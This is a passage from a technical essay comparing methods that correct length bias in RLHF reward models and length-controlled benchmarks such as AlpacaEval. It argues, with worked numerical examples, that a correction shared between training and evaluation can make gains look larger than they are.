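Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one. A third loss pushes the two heads' weight vectors closer to perpendicular. A quality head with all its weights at zero could satisfy both extra losses without measuring quality, so *ODIN* normalises the weights. After training the reward model, the researchers discard the length head and use $r^Q$ alone for reinforcement learning.

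Discarding the length head relies on additivity, just as dropping the length term does in AlpacaEval's regression.

*ODIN* removes linear correlation between reward and length, which is weaker than making the reward independent of length. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally common, and a quality head gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The Pearson correlation is zero, but length completely determines the reward, and a model trained on it would learn to write 200 tokens whatever the question. *ODIN* also reports two rank correlations, which detect any steady rise or fall, even a curved one. Both were below 0.01, which is evidence against a steady trend but doesn't rule out a pattern like the one in this example, where the rank correlations are also zero.

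A zero correlation with length can also hide differences between prompts, because *ODIN* computes the correlation over whole batches. The quality head could favour long answers about travel itineraries and short ones about capital cities, and the two effects could cancel. Users might want that, or it might reflect two opposite biases. Fein and colleagues note that corrections judged by a statistic pooled over prompts do not necessarily carry over to best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the best of several answers to the same prompt.

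In *ODIN*'s test data, the longer answer was preferred in 66% of pairs. If some of those answers won because they were more complete, a perfect measure of quality would correlate with length. The quality head's scores must not correlate with length, so they have to either undervalue content or offset its value by penalizing length.

### Curves instead of lines

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, which they count in characters:

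$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt and answer together, and $|x|$ is the length of the answer alone. The method estimates the bias at a given length from the average reward of answers about that long. Suppose a 2,000-character answer has a reward of 3.0 and a 1,000-character answer has 2.5. If answers near those lengths average 2.8 and 1.9, the longer answer would be expected to lead by 0.9 on length alone. It leads by only 0.5, so after calibration it is 0.4 behind.

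A plain average requires choosing a range of lengths to average over. Too narrow a range leaves few answers to average, and too wide a range blurs the curve. The main version of the method therefore uses LOWESS, a standard smoothing method. For each answer, LOWESS takes the third of the dataset closest to it in length and gives the nearest answers the most weight (an answer halfway to the edge of this neighbourhood counts for 0.67). It fits a straight line to these answers and takes the line's value at the original answer's length. It then reduces the weight of answers whose rewards lie far from the fit and repeats the process. The fitted values form a curve that can follow bends in the data.

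To use this for training, Huang and colleagues took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them and calibrated all the scores together. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair for DPO.

The method depends on a strong assumption, which they state openly. For any two lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, the true reward margin must average zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x_1) - r^*(x_2) \,\big|\, |x_1| = c_1,\ |x_2| = c_2\big] = 0$$

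The calibration assumes that, across the dataset, answers of 2,000 characters are on average no better or worse than answers of 200, though a particular long answer can still be better than a particular short one. This assumption fails if short answers to the prompts tend to be incomplete. It also fails if better models write longer answers, since the method would treat those models' advantage as bias. If quality does rise with length on average, the fitted curve includes both that rise and the bias, and the calibration subtracts both. More data or better smoothing wouldn't help, because the rewards alone aren't enough to separate the two.

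Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, for example if every prompt asks for a concise answer, so they multiply the curve by $\gamma$ before subtracting it. The assumption fails on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, where the shorter answer is the better one 60% of the time. The best average result there came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which subtracts more than the whole estimated effect. A dataset in which longer answers were better would need a $\gamma$ below 1, but choosing the value requires already knowing how quality varies with length.

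Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a neural network to learn the curve. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and leaves its length bias in place. A second, much smaller network then learns to predict that model's rewards from the answer's length alone. It first converts the length into 32 numbers using sine and cosine waves, much as language models encode word positions, which makes a curve easier to represent. Training maximizes the correlation between predicted and actual rewards.

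In the last stage, the reward model trains on preference pairs again, with an added penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the rewards change. The penalty uses Pearson correlation, as *ODIN*'s does, but with the curve instead of length itself. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the small network could learn the hump, and the penalty would then apply in full. If the small network always found the best curve, the penalty would reach zero only when the average reward was the same at every length.

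Huang and colleagues get the same result by subtraction, so FiMi-RM makes no more allowance for useful length than their method does. Zhao and colleagues say in their limitations section that the right correlation between preference and length may not be zero, since people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

### The shape FiMi-RM found

The fitted curve directly shows the relationship between length and reward, whose shape other methods assume. Zhao and colleagues trained their reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data. Below 100 tokens, the reward rose almost in a straight line with length. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly. A preprint of the same work, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), also split the longer answers at 200 tokens, a division the published version drops. In the preprint, the reward rose more slowly and unevenly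 from 100 to 200 tokens and showed no trend distinguishable from noise above 200.

The part of the curve for long answers is probably based on little data. In Park and colleagues' figures for Anthropic's dialogues, preferred answers averaged about 80 tokens with a standard deviation of 74, so answers above 200 tokens should be uncommon. The curve also reflects everything that makes reward vary with length. Part of its steep rise at the start may be deserved, because a 20-token answer often leaves out something the user needed.

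Even so, a fixed penalty per token can't correct a bend like this at every length. Suppose the bias grows by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops growing. A penalty of 0.01 per token is exactly right for answers of up to 100 tokens, but it takes 3.0 off a 300-token answer whose bias is only 1.0. Lowering the penalty to 0.0033 per token corrects the 300-token answer but leaves two-thirds of the bias in a 100-token one.

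The models that Huang and colleagues trained wrote around 1,500 to 2,400 characters per answer on AlpacaEval, which is roughly 350 to 550 tokens and well past the steep part of the curve. If reward models behaved the same way at those lengths, a penalty would have little length effect left to remove. But they may not, because Park and colleagues found a strong linear relation between length and DPO's implied reward in the kind of long answers that the training data lacked.

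AlpacaEval's tanh curve also flattens, but it depends on the difference in length between two answers, whereas FiMi-RM's curve depends on the length of each answer. For answers of 500 and 600 tokens, FiMi-RM's curve suggests almost no difference in bias. The AlpacaEval regression could still make a sizeable correction if 100 tokens was a large difference for that model.

### Assumptions side by side

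Fein and colleagues avoid having to choose a curve by working inside the reward model. They record the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the reward, on wordy and concise versions of the same correct maths answers. The difference between the average activations for the two versions gives a direction that represents wordiness. Before the model computes the reward for a new answer, they subtract the part of the answer's activations that lies along this direction. If the final step from activations to reward is linear, as it is in most reward models, this subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the wordiness measured in the activations. The correction is therefore still additive, but it uses an internal measure of wordiness instead of a token count.

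Their aim is also narrower than zero correlation. They want length to make no difference between equally correct answers, which is sensible for school maths. But two travel itineraries can both be correct while the longer one is more useful, and removing the wordiness direction might also remove some of the credit for that usefulness.

The last column of the table says whether longer answers can still earn more reward on average after the correction.

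| Method | Assumed shape of the length effect | Additivity assumed? | Can length keep a value of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | Straight line | Yes | Yes, if the price is below the full effect |
| Length-regularised DPO | Straight line | Yes | Yes, if the price is below the full effect |
| LD-DPO | None; tokens beyond the shorter answer's length count for less | No separate length term | Partly, depending on the factor |
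| *ODIN* | Straight line, for the correlation it removes | Yes | No, apart from effects with no linear trend |
| Post-hoc calibration | Any smooth curve | Yes | Not at $\gamma = 1$; partly at lower values |
| FiMi-RM | Any curve the small network can learn | In effect, since one curve covers all prompts | No |
| Removing a wordiness direction | None in tokens; one direction in the activations | Yes, for wordiness | Yes, but not between equally correct answers |

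## How can a shared assumption make a method look better than it is?

Length-regularised DPO is a training loss and length-controlled AlpacaEval is a benchmark score, but both are logistic regressions that explain a preference as quality plus length. If $\hat r$ stands for the reward that a DPO model implies, the two formulas are:

$$\text{DPO:}\quad P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

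$$\text{AlpacaEval:}\quad P(z_m \succ z_b) = \sigma\big(\text{model} + \text{instruction} + \phi \tanh(\text{scaled length difference})\big)$$

In DPO the researchers choose $\alpha$ before training, which makes the length term an offset (a term with a fixed coefficient), whereas in AlpacaEval $\phi$ is fitted. Both then discard the length term. AlpacaEval leaves it out of the win rate, and the trained assistant's probabilities depend only on $\hat r$, so the assistant doesn't learn the part of the preferences that the length term explained.

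This comparison and the three worked examples below are original analysis, and the examples use invented numbers. Dubois and colleagues suggest using their regression to correct rewards in RLHF too. Anyone who did that and then scored the result on AlpacaEval would be applying much the same correction twice.

The training and evaluation corrections usually use different curves for length. Park and colleagues use a straight line, for example, while AlpacaEval uses a tanh. A paper that trains with one and evaluates with the other still usually assumes in both places that the effect of length is additive and that length, along with whatever tends to come with it, has no value.

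### Counting useful content as bias

Suppose a training correction teaches a model to write shorter answers. The shortening removes content worth 0.3 log-odds to a reader, and the judge subtracts another 0.2 just because the answers are shorter. Better wording adds 0.1. An evaluation correction then adds back the whole effect of length, 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

| | Change in log-odds | Win rate against the old model |
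|---|---|---|
| True quality | −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2 | 45.0% |
| Raw judge | −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.4 | 40.1% |
| Corrected metric | −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1 | 52.5% |

The new model is worse than the old one, but the corrected metric scores it higher. If the training penalty also offsets the full 0.5, the shorter answers score 0.1 higher on the corrected reward too, which is why the model learned to write them.

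More generally, let $v$ be the value of the lost content, $b$ the judge's bias against the shorter answers and $w$ the improvement in wording. The true change is $w - v$, the raw score is $w - v - b$, and the corrected score is $w$. The raw score is too low by $b$, and the corrected score is too high by $v$. The correction brings the score closer to the truth only if $v$ is smaller than $b$, that is, if less than half of the length effect, $v + b$, reflects useful content. When $w$ is positive but smaller than $v$, the corrected score shows an improvement even though the answers got worse.

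A regression can easily pick up $v$ along with $b$. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges scored answers against a list of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the criteria, and every judge's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet average scores were nearly identical (0.875 and 0.868) for the three sets of answers that averaged about 230 characters and the three that averaged about 520. A regression that compared answers only within questions would find a large length effect consisting almost entirely of $v$, and removing it would penalise complete answers. These judges had a rubric to follow, so a judge that just picks the better of two answers may well have more $b$.

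*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers a comparable measurement for people. The researchers built pairs of outputs to differ in quality, and the better output was almost always the longer one. Annotators preferred the excellent outputs 70.3% of the time. When the researchers regenerated the outputs to reverse which was longer, this preference fell to 43.7%. If the effects of quality and length add, quality contributes 7.0 percentage points and length 13.3, since 50 + 7.0 + 13.3 = 70.3 and 50 + 7.0 − 13.3 = 43.7. *JudgmentBench* cautions against calling the 13.3 points length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and the regeneration may have changed quality in other ways. In the notation above, the 13.3 points measure $v + b$.

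*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) has the same difficulty with votes from Compar:IA, a French chatbot arena, where greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. The paper notes that a longer answer may also be more complete. Controlling for formatting alone gave ratings that correlated at 0.967 with the standard ones, and adding length and linguistic features lowered the correlation to 0.931. The extra controls therefore changed the ratings more, but the correlations don't show whether this brought them closer to true quality or further from it.

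People have to decide what counts as bias, because the data can't settle it. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation." To illustrate the difference between style and substance, they imagine a model that gives "long, detailed, flowery responses" but is weak on substance. Flowery language is a matter of style, but users often ask for detail.

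### Using the same wrong curve

Now suppose that length has no value, so its whole effect is bias, but both corrections get the shape of that bias wrong. The bias rises by 0.4 for every 100 tokens up to 200 tokens and is flat after that. The training correction and the metric both subtract 0.2 per 100 tokens at every length. That estimate is plausible because it is the average rate at which the bias grows between 0 and 400 tokens.

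| Answer length (tokens) | Actual bias | Correction | Residual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

A model that starts out writing 400-token responses can gain 0.4 in corrected reward by writing 200-token responses of the same quality, and training will produce that change if it can. The corrected metric also rises by 0.4, which turns an even match into a 59.9% win rate. The raw judge would correctly score the match as a tie, because the bias is 0.8 at both lengths.

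Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of roughly this shape, steep below 100 tokens and much flatter above. They also looked at which of eight answers each reward model picked. *ODIN*, which removes only linear correlation with length, moved the choices mainly towards medium-length answers, while their own method picked more short ones. A leftover hump like the one in the table would produce that pattern, but so would a set of prompts for which medium-length answers were best.

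The example overstates the problem for AlpacaEval, because AlpacaEval estimates its length coefficient from each model's own comparisons. If all the answers, including the baseline's, were longer than 200 tokens, length would not affect the verdicts, so the coefficient should come out near zero and the correction would do almost nothing. The problem returns when some answers fall on the steep part of the curve and others on the flat part, because one coefficient has to fit both. Arena's shared coefficient is more prone to this problem.

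A method can look better than it is even when the two correction curves differ. At length $\ell$, the bias is $b(\ell)$, the training correction subtracts $c_T(\ell)$, and the metric subtracts $c_M(\ell)$. Training moves the model towards lengths where $b - c_T$ is larger. The metric overstates the result if $b - c_M$ is also larger there. A straight line and a tanh curve can both subtract too little at 200 tokens, though usually by different amounts.

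### Selecting and measuring with correlated errors

The remaining mechanism applies to any error shared by the training signal and the metric, even if no one can describe it with a curve. Let $Q$ be an answer's true quality, $T = Q + e_T$ the training signal and $M = Q + e_M$ the metric. Assume for now that $Q$ and both errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the errors are unrelated to quality.

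If we select answers that score $t$ on the training signal $T$, they are on average only $0.5t$ better than typical answers, because half of the variance in $T$ comes from quality and half from error. If the metric's errors are unrelated to the training errors, the metric's score also rises by $0.5t$ and measures the gain correctly. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the metric's score rises by $0.9t$.

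To derive these numbers, use the fact that for jointly normal variables with mean zero, the expected value of any variable $A$ given $T = t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid T = t] = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, T)}{\text{Var}(T)}\, t$$

Let the variances of $Q$, $e_T$ and $e_M$ be $\sigma_Q^2$, $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_M^2$, and let the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of $T$ is $\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_T^2$. Its covariance with $Q$ is $\sigma_Q^2$, and its covariance with $M$ is $\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_M$. This gives

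$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid T = t] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_T^2}\, t \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[M \mid T = t] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_M}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_T^2}\, t$$

Dividing the measured gain by the true gain gives the factor by which the metric exaggerates:

$$\frac{\text{measured gain}}{\text{true gain}} = 1 + \frac{\rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_M}{\sigma_Q^2}$$

With all variances equal to 1, this is $1 + \rho$, so a correlation of 0.8 makes the gain look 1.8 times as large as it is.

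Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) already give the formula for $Q$ in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise. They also show that it is too optimistic. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The formula predicts that true reward keeps rising with the smaller model's score, but in their experiments it rose and then fell. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. They give the example that longer answers might always be better within that data but not beyond it.

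Researchers have partly measured how strongly real errors correlate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared the verdicts of LLM judges with reference labels. Among ten judges built from small open-weight models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

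With unit variances, the formula implies that those correlations would lead to a gain being exaggerated by 21% and 56%. The second figure is probably too high, because the three frontier judges were right 91–93% of the time, so their errors should be small compared with real differences in quality. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, that figure would fall to 14%. The correlations also cover every kind of mistake, and errors about length could be more or less correlated than mistakes overall.

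Using a judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. A similar problem arises when the judge and the model under test make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family.

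Averaging over many judges removes only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the error of an average of $J$ judges, each with error variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)$$

With $\rho = 0.56$, averaging more judges can never bring the variance below 56% of a single judge's. The paper also proves an upper limit on how far the winning answer's score can overstate its quality when the judges' average score is used to pick the best of $K$ candidates. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the limit grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so searching 64 candidates instead of 4 raises it by a factor of about 1.7.

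All of this assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. An excessive length penalty breaks that assumption, because it takes the most from complete answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the case where the goal and the error are related. In the present notation, if $c$ is the covariance between quality and the training error, hard selection on the training signal raises quality in proportion to

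$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + c}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2c}$$

This fraction is always positive if quality varies more than the error does, but it can be negative if the error varies more. For example, if $\sigma_Q^2 = 1$, $\sigma_T^2 = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.5 / 2 = −0.25, so quality falls by a quarter of a unit for every unit gained on the training signal. If a metric's error has the same variance and the same covariance with quality, and a correlation of 0.9 with the training error, the metric rises by 0.8 for the same gain, even though the model has become worse.

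Even when quality keeps rising, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, for normal variables, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among the highest-scoring cases. A metric can therefore work well for separating weak models from strong ones but be nearly useless for ranking the strongest.

### When sharing is harmless

In every example the metric's gain is the true gain plus the change in the metric's own error:

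$$\Delta M = \Delta Q + \Delta e_M$$

The last term was 0.3 when the metric counted content as bias, 0.4 when it used the wrong curve, and $0.4t$ when the errors correlated at 0.8. Sharing an assumption doesn't harm the measurement if this term is zero, which can happen in two ordinary ways.

The shared assumption may be true. In school maths, which Fein and colleagues used as their test case, a training correction and a metric could both treat wordy and concise correct answers as equal without misleading anybody. Maths answers can also be checked against an answer key. When reward models chose among 64 attempts at each problem, Fein and colleagues' correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answer from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain is small, but a length bias in the metric can't have produced it, because the metric only compared answers with the key.

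Alternatively, the error may be real but unaffected by optimisation. If a judge underrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels when we compare two answers to that prompt, so training can't exploit it. An error that depends only on length also cancels when we compare models whose answers are equally long.

Weng and colleagues' comparisons at matched lengths benefit from this. With Qwen3-4B, their method averaged 32.28 over three benchmarks with 2,845 tokens per response, while two rival methods scored 29.20 with 2,824 tokens and 29.14 with 2,877. A bias that depended only on length could hardly explain a three-point gap between models whose lengths differ by about 1%. Such a bias could affect the comparison with the version trained without length control, which scored 32.04 with 4,207 tokens. However, the lengths are less closely matched than they appear, because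 the token counts include the model's reasoning before it answers, which a judge would not normally see.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that when a reward model ranks two outputs wrongly, the mistake can be harmless or even useful to policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning used in RLHF. But even if an error speeds up learning, the same error in the evaluation metric could overstate how much the model improved.

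### Why a gain on the shared metric is weak evidence

In the earlier example, the model learned to write shorter answers, and its raw score fell by 0.4 while its corrected score rose by 0.1. Those scores follow from assuming that the lost content was worth 0.3 and the judge's bias was 0.2, but a different pair of assumptions gives the same scores.

| | Some of the lost text was useful | All of the lost text was padding |
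|---|---|---|
| Value of lost content | 0.3 | 0 |
| Judge's bias | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wording improvement | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Raw score | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Corrected score | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| True change in quality | −0.2 | +0.1 |

No amount of data on these two scores can distinguish the columns. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general result for groups of judges. If you add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, every score stays the same. When that amount depends on length, the same scores can be consistent both with longer answers being better and with every judge being biased towards them. Only information from outside the scores, or a further assumption, can settle which is right.

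The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. In the table the ratio is exactly 1, so the scores shouldn't change anyone's mind about which column is correct.

Real cases are less extreme, because exploiting the shared assumption may not produce a gain on the shared metric. Suppose a gain has a 90% chance of appearing if the method truly improves answers and an 80% chance if it only exploits the assumption. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise their probability of real improvement from 50% to about 53%. If a method would pass a different test 80% of the time when it truly improves answers and only 20% of the time when it exploits the assumption, the ratio is 4, and a pass should raise that probability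 from 50% to 80%.

The shared metric is much better at ruling out a third possibility, that the training did nothing. If training that did nothing would show such a gain only 5% of the time, training that really improved the answers is 18 times as likely to show it. I think such results feel more convincing than they should because they are strong evidence that something changed, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the answers got better.

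The same problem affects results that don't look like scores on a shared metric. Zhao and colleagues tested their corrected reward model on human preference pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where they had preferred the longer one. They interpret the fall as a sign that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut. But accuracy on those pairs would also fall if the model had stopped rewarding content that made the longer answers better. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% to 69.8%), which is consistent with both explanations.

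A second benchmark with the same correction adds less evidence than an independent one would. A model that gains on one length-controlled benchmark by dropping useful content will probably gain on the next in the same way, so the second result is nearly as likely if the model is exploiting the correction as if it has really improved. If the two results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply, and two ratios of 1.125 would raise the 50% to about 56%. Because they share a correction, the increase is smaller.

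## What do published results on length correction show?

The raw win rate contains no evaluation correction, so a mistake in the correction can't inflate it. If the judge favours length, the raw rate understates the quality of answers that have become shorter, as in the earlier worked example. So if the raw rate rises while the answers get shorter, quality has probably risen by at least as much. This is the most convincing result that papers on length correction usually report. A falling raw rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model got worse or that the judge marked down good short answers. Even a rising rate doesn't rule out errors unrelated to length, such as a bias towards confident prose that the judge shares with the reward model.

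### Raw win rates and shorter answers

Zhao and colleagues report raw win rates, corrected win rates and lengths for every method they tested. They used FiMi-RM, their corrected reward model, in two ways. In best-of-8, it picked one of eight answers to each prompt. For DPO, it replaced the human labels on 8,000 existing preference pairs, and they trained a model on the result. GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of the same model before any preference training. The table shows how the results changed when FiMi-RM replaced an ordinary reward model.

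| Setting | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, Qwen2.5-7B | 638 → 543 | 73.8% → 76.4% | 68.3% → 72.6% |
| Best of 8, Gemma2-9B | 756 → 534 | 65.8% → 67.8% | 62.9% → 66.7% |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,089 → 757 | 61.7% → 67.3% | 58.6% → 62.2% |
| DPO, Gemma2-9B | 1,135 → 773 | 59.8% → 61.6% | 57.4% → 59.5% |

The raw rate rose in all four settings. With 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to about 2.3 points, so only the 5.6-point rise is clearly more than noise. The four rises together are more convincing than any one of the small ones, although they are not fully independent because the settings share training data and prompts.

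The DPO result for Qwen also shows that the evaluation correction doesn't always take more points off a wordier model. It took 5.2 points off the model that wrote 757 characters per answer and only 3.2 off the one that wrote 1,089. This can happen because AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. Here the corrected score understates the raw gain.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a linear length penalty and *ODIN*. Both shortened the answers in all four settings, and each raised the raw win rate in three of them, by at most 1.7 points.

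The 2025 preprint by Zhao and colleagues used the small Qwen2.5-1.5B where the published version uses Gemma. FiMi-RM's answers were again shorter than the ordinary reward model's in all four settings, and the raw rate rose in three. In the fourth, DPO with the small model, the raw rate fell from 79.7% to 79.4% while the length-controlled rate rose from 73.7% to 73.8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge's length bias kept the raw rate down, and they may be right, but changes this small don't need an explanation.

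### Correction without a length curve

FiMi-RM has to estimate how reward varies with length. Two other methods avoid this by constructing training examples in which length can't explain the preference.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) built such examples by sampling 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites keep the meaning but change the length by adding or removing filler, repeated sentences and redundant phrases. Others keep the length but make the content worse, for instance by dropping details.

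They used the first kind to look for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. If it scores B higher once A has been cut to B's length, they conclude that length decided the original ranking. By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias. They then trained a new reward model to score B above the shortened A, and original answers above worse answers of the same length.

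This method has no length coefficient, but it assumes that GPT-4o-mini can shorten an answer without making it worse and that the reward model's preference at equal length is correct. If the shortened A omits something useful, the new reward model learns to disregard the omission. The sample contains only pairs whose longer answer was preferred, so such mistakes would mostly push the model towards brevity.

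Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, first with the ordinary reward model and then with the corrected one. Average length fell from 2,048 to 1,118, but the raw win rate still rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. In log-odds, the raw gain is 0.19 and the length-controlled gain is 0.93. The raw result supports some improvement, but about four-fifths of the length-controlled gain comes from the evaluation's correction.

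It is not entirely clear which model was the judge. Kim and colleagues followed the AlpacaEval protocol with Llama-2-7B-chat as the reference, but they also call that model the judge. If it was, GPT-4's known preference for length is little evidence that this judge also favours long answers, and the raw gain is a lower bound only if the judge doesn't favour short ones.

Their version of *ODIN*, rebuilt on the same 3-billion-parameter model, gave even shorter answers (1,026 on average). But its raw win rate was 11.3% and its length-controlled rate 12.2%, both lower than the model's rates before reinforcement learning (25.7% and 17.0%). So a model can't get a high length-controlled score just by being brief. *ODIN* did much better in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Both papers used it as a baseline for a competing method, so neither is a good guide to how well it works when its own developers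 tune it.

In response-conditioned modelling, Cai and colleagues train a reward model on comparisons that keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. If people preferred a 300-word answer, for example, the method adds an instruction that the answer violates, such as a 150-word limit, and trains the model to score the answer higher under the original prompt. If people rejected an answer, the method adds an instruction that the answer meets and trains the model to score it higher under the new prompt. Because the answer is the same in both cases being compared, the model can't use length alone to predict which should score higher, and has to learn whether the length suits the prompt.

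This allows length to matter when a user asks for it, which a target of zero correlation does not. In their DPO results, Cai and colleagues report the highest "quality win ratios" with shorter responses than the other baselines. If the ratio includes no length adjustment, this result has the same form as those for FiMi-RM and the rewritten pairs.

### Models compared at the same length

Park and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. They varied the length penalty $\alpha$ and the parameter $\beta$, which controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. For each setting, they sampled 256 answers and had GPT-4 compare each one with the answer people had preferred in the dataset. They then plotted the win rate, without correcting it for length, against average length.

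At the same $\beta$, adding the penalty made answers much shorter. The raw win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 answers, a win rate near 50% has a 90% confidence interval of about ±5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

Park and colleagues find these results promising because GPT-4 favours long answers. If GPT-4 took points off for brevity and the score still held steady, something else about the answers must have improved. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how strongly GPT-4 favours length on these tasks, which they didn't measure.

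Their headline gains come from a different comparison. Penalised models with a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models with $\beta = 0.5$. Their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and close to 15% on summaries, and both differences were statistically significant. Because the answers were about equally long on average, a bias that depends only on length can explain little or none of these differences.

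But the models in this comparison differ in $\beta$ as well as in the penalty. A $\beta$ of 0.5 keeps a model close to where it started, and the penalised models had moved significantly further. Some of the 20% must therefore come from more preference training. The comparison shows that the penalty lets training go further without making the answers longer, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on quality.

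The amount of shortening also varies between experiments. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, neither a length penalty nor length-regularised DPO shortened answers by much when added to a model trained over several rounds.

### Gains on the corrected score

Huang and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration by training Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with DPO, using two reward models for each. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and about 7 for Gemma, compared with the uncorrected reward. Answers also got shorter in all four cases (from 2,404 to 1,867 characters in one). They don't report raw win rates for these models.

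These gains are larger than those in most of the other papers, but the score could have risen because quality improved, because the metric over-credited shorter responses, or both. A plain length penalty produced most of the improvement, with gains of 7 to 8 points for Llama and 3 to 5 for Gemma.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, then compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking from August 2024 and a length-adjusted version of it. The calibrated rankings usually agreed better with the length-adjusted version, which Huang and colleagues took as further validation of the method.

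That inference is circular. If better models write longer answers, calibration removes this advantage from one ranking and the length adjustment removes it from the other. The two rankings then agree more closely, but both become less accurate. The adjustments are also closely related. *What Wins a Vote?* explains that Arena's style control adapts AlpacaEval's length regression to Arena votes.

Averaging the correlations over the eight reward models shows how much the choice of ranking matters.

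| Arena ranking | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.853 | 0.921 |
| August 2024, ordinary votes | 0.886 | 0.895 |
| February 2024, ordinary votes | 0.845 | 0.949 |

On the August votes, nearly all the improvement depends on the length adjustment. The February ranking is better evidence for calibration because agreement rose a lot without any adjustment to the votes. However, the February ranking covers fewer models, and its large gain did not carry over to the August ranking.

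Zhao and colleagues report both raw and length-controlled win rates, but describe the length-controlled rate as "a more accurate metric that reflects the text generation quality". They acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length. If they do, FiMi-RM has the wrong target, and the length-controlled rate may be less accurate than the raw rate for models that differ in how much useful detail they give. Their raw results make this less of a concern.

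### Accuracy of the corrected reward models

Another way to test a correction is to check how often the reward model picks the better of two answers. This test doesn't use a length regression, but its result depends on how often the better answer in the test set is the longer one.

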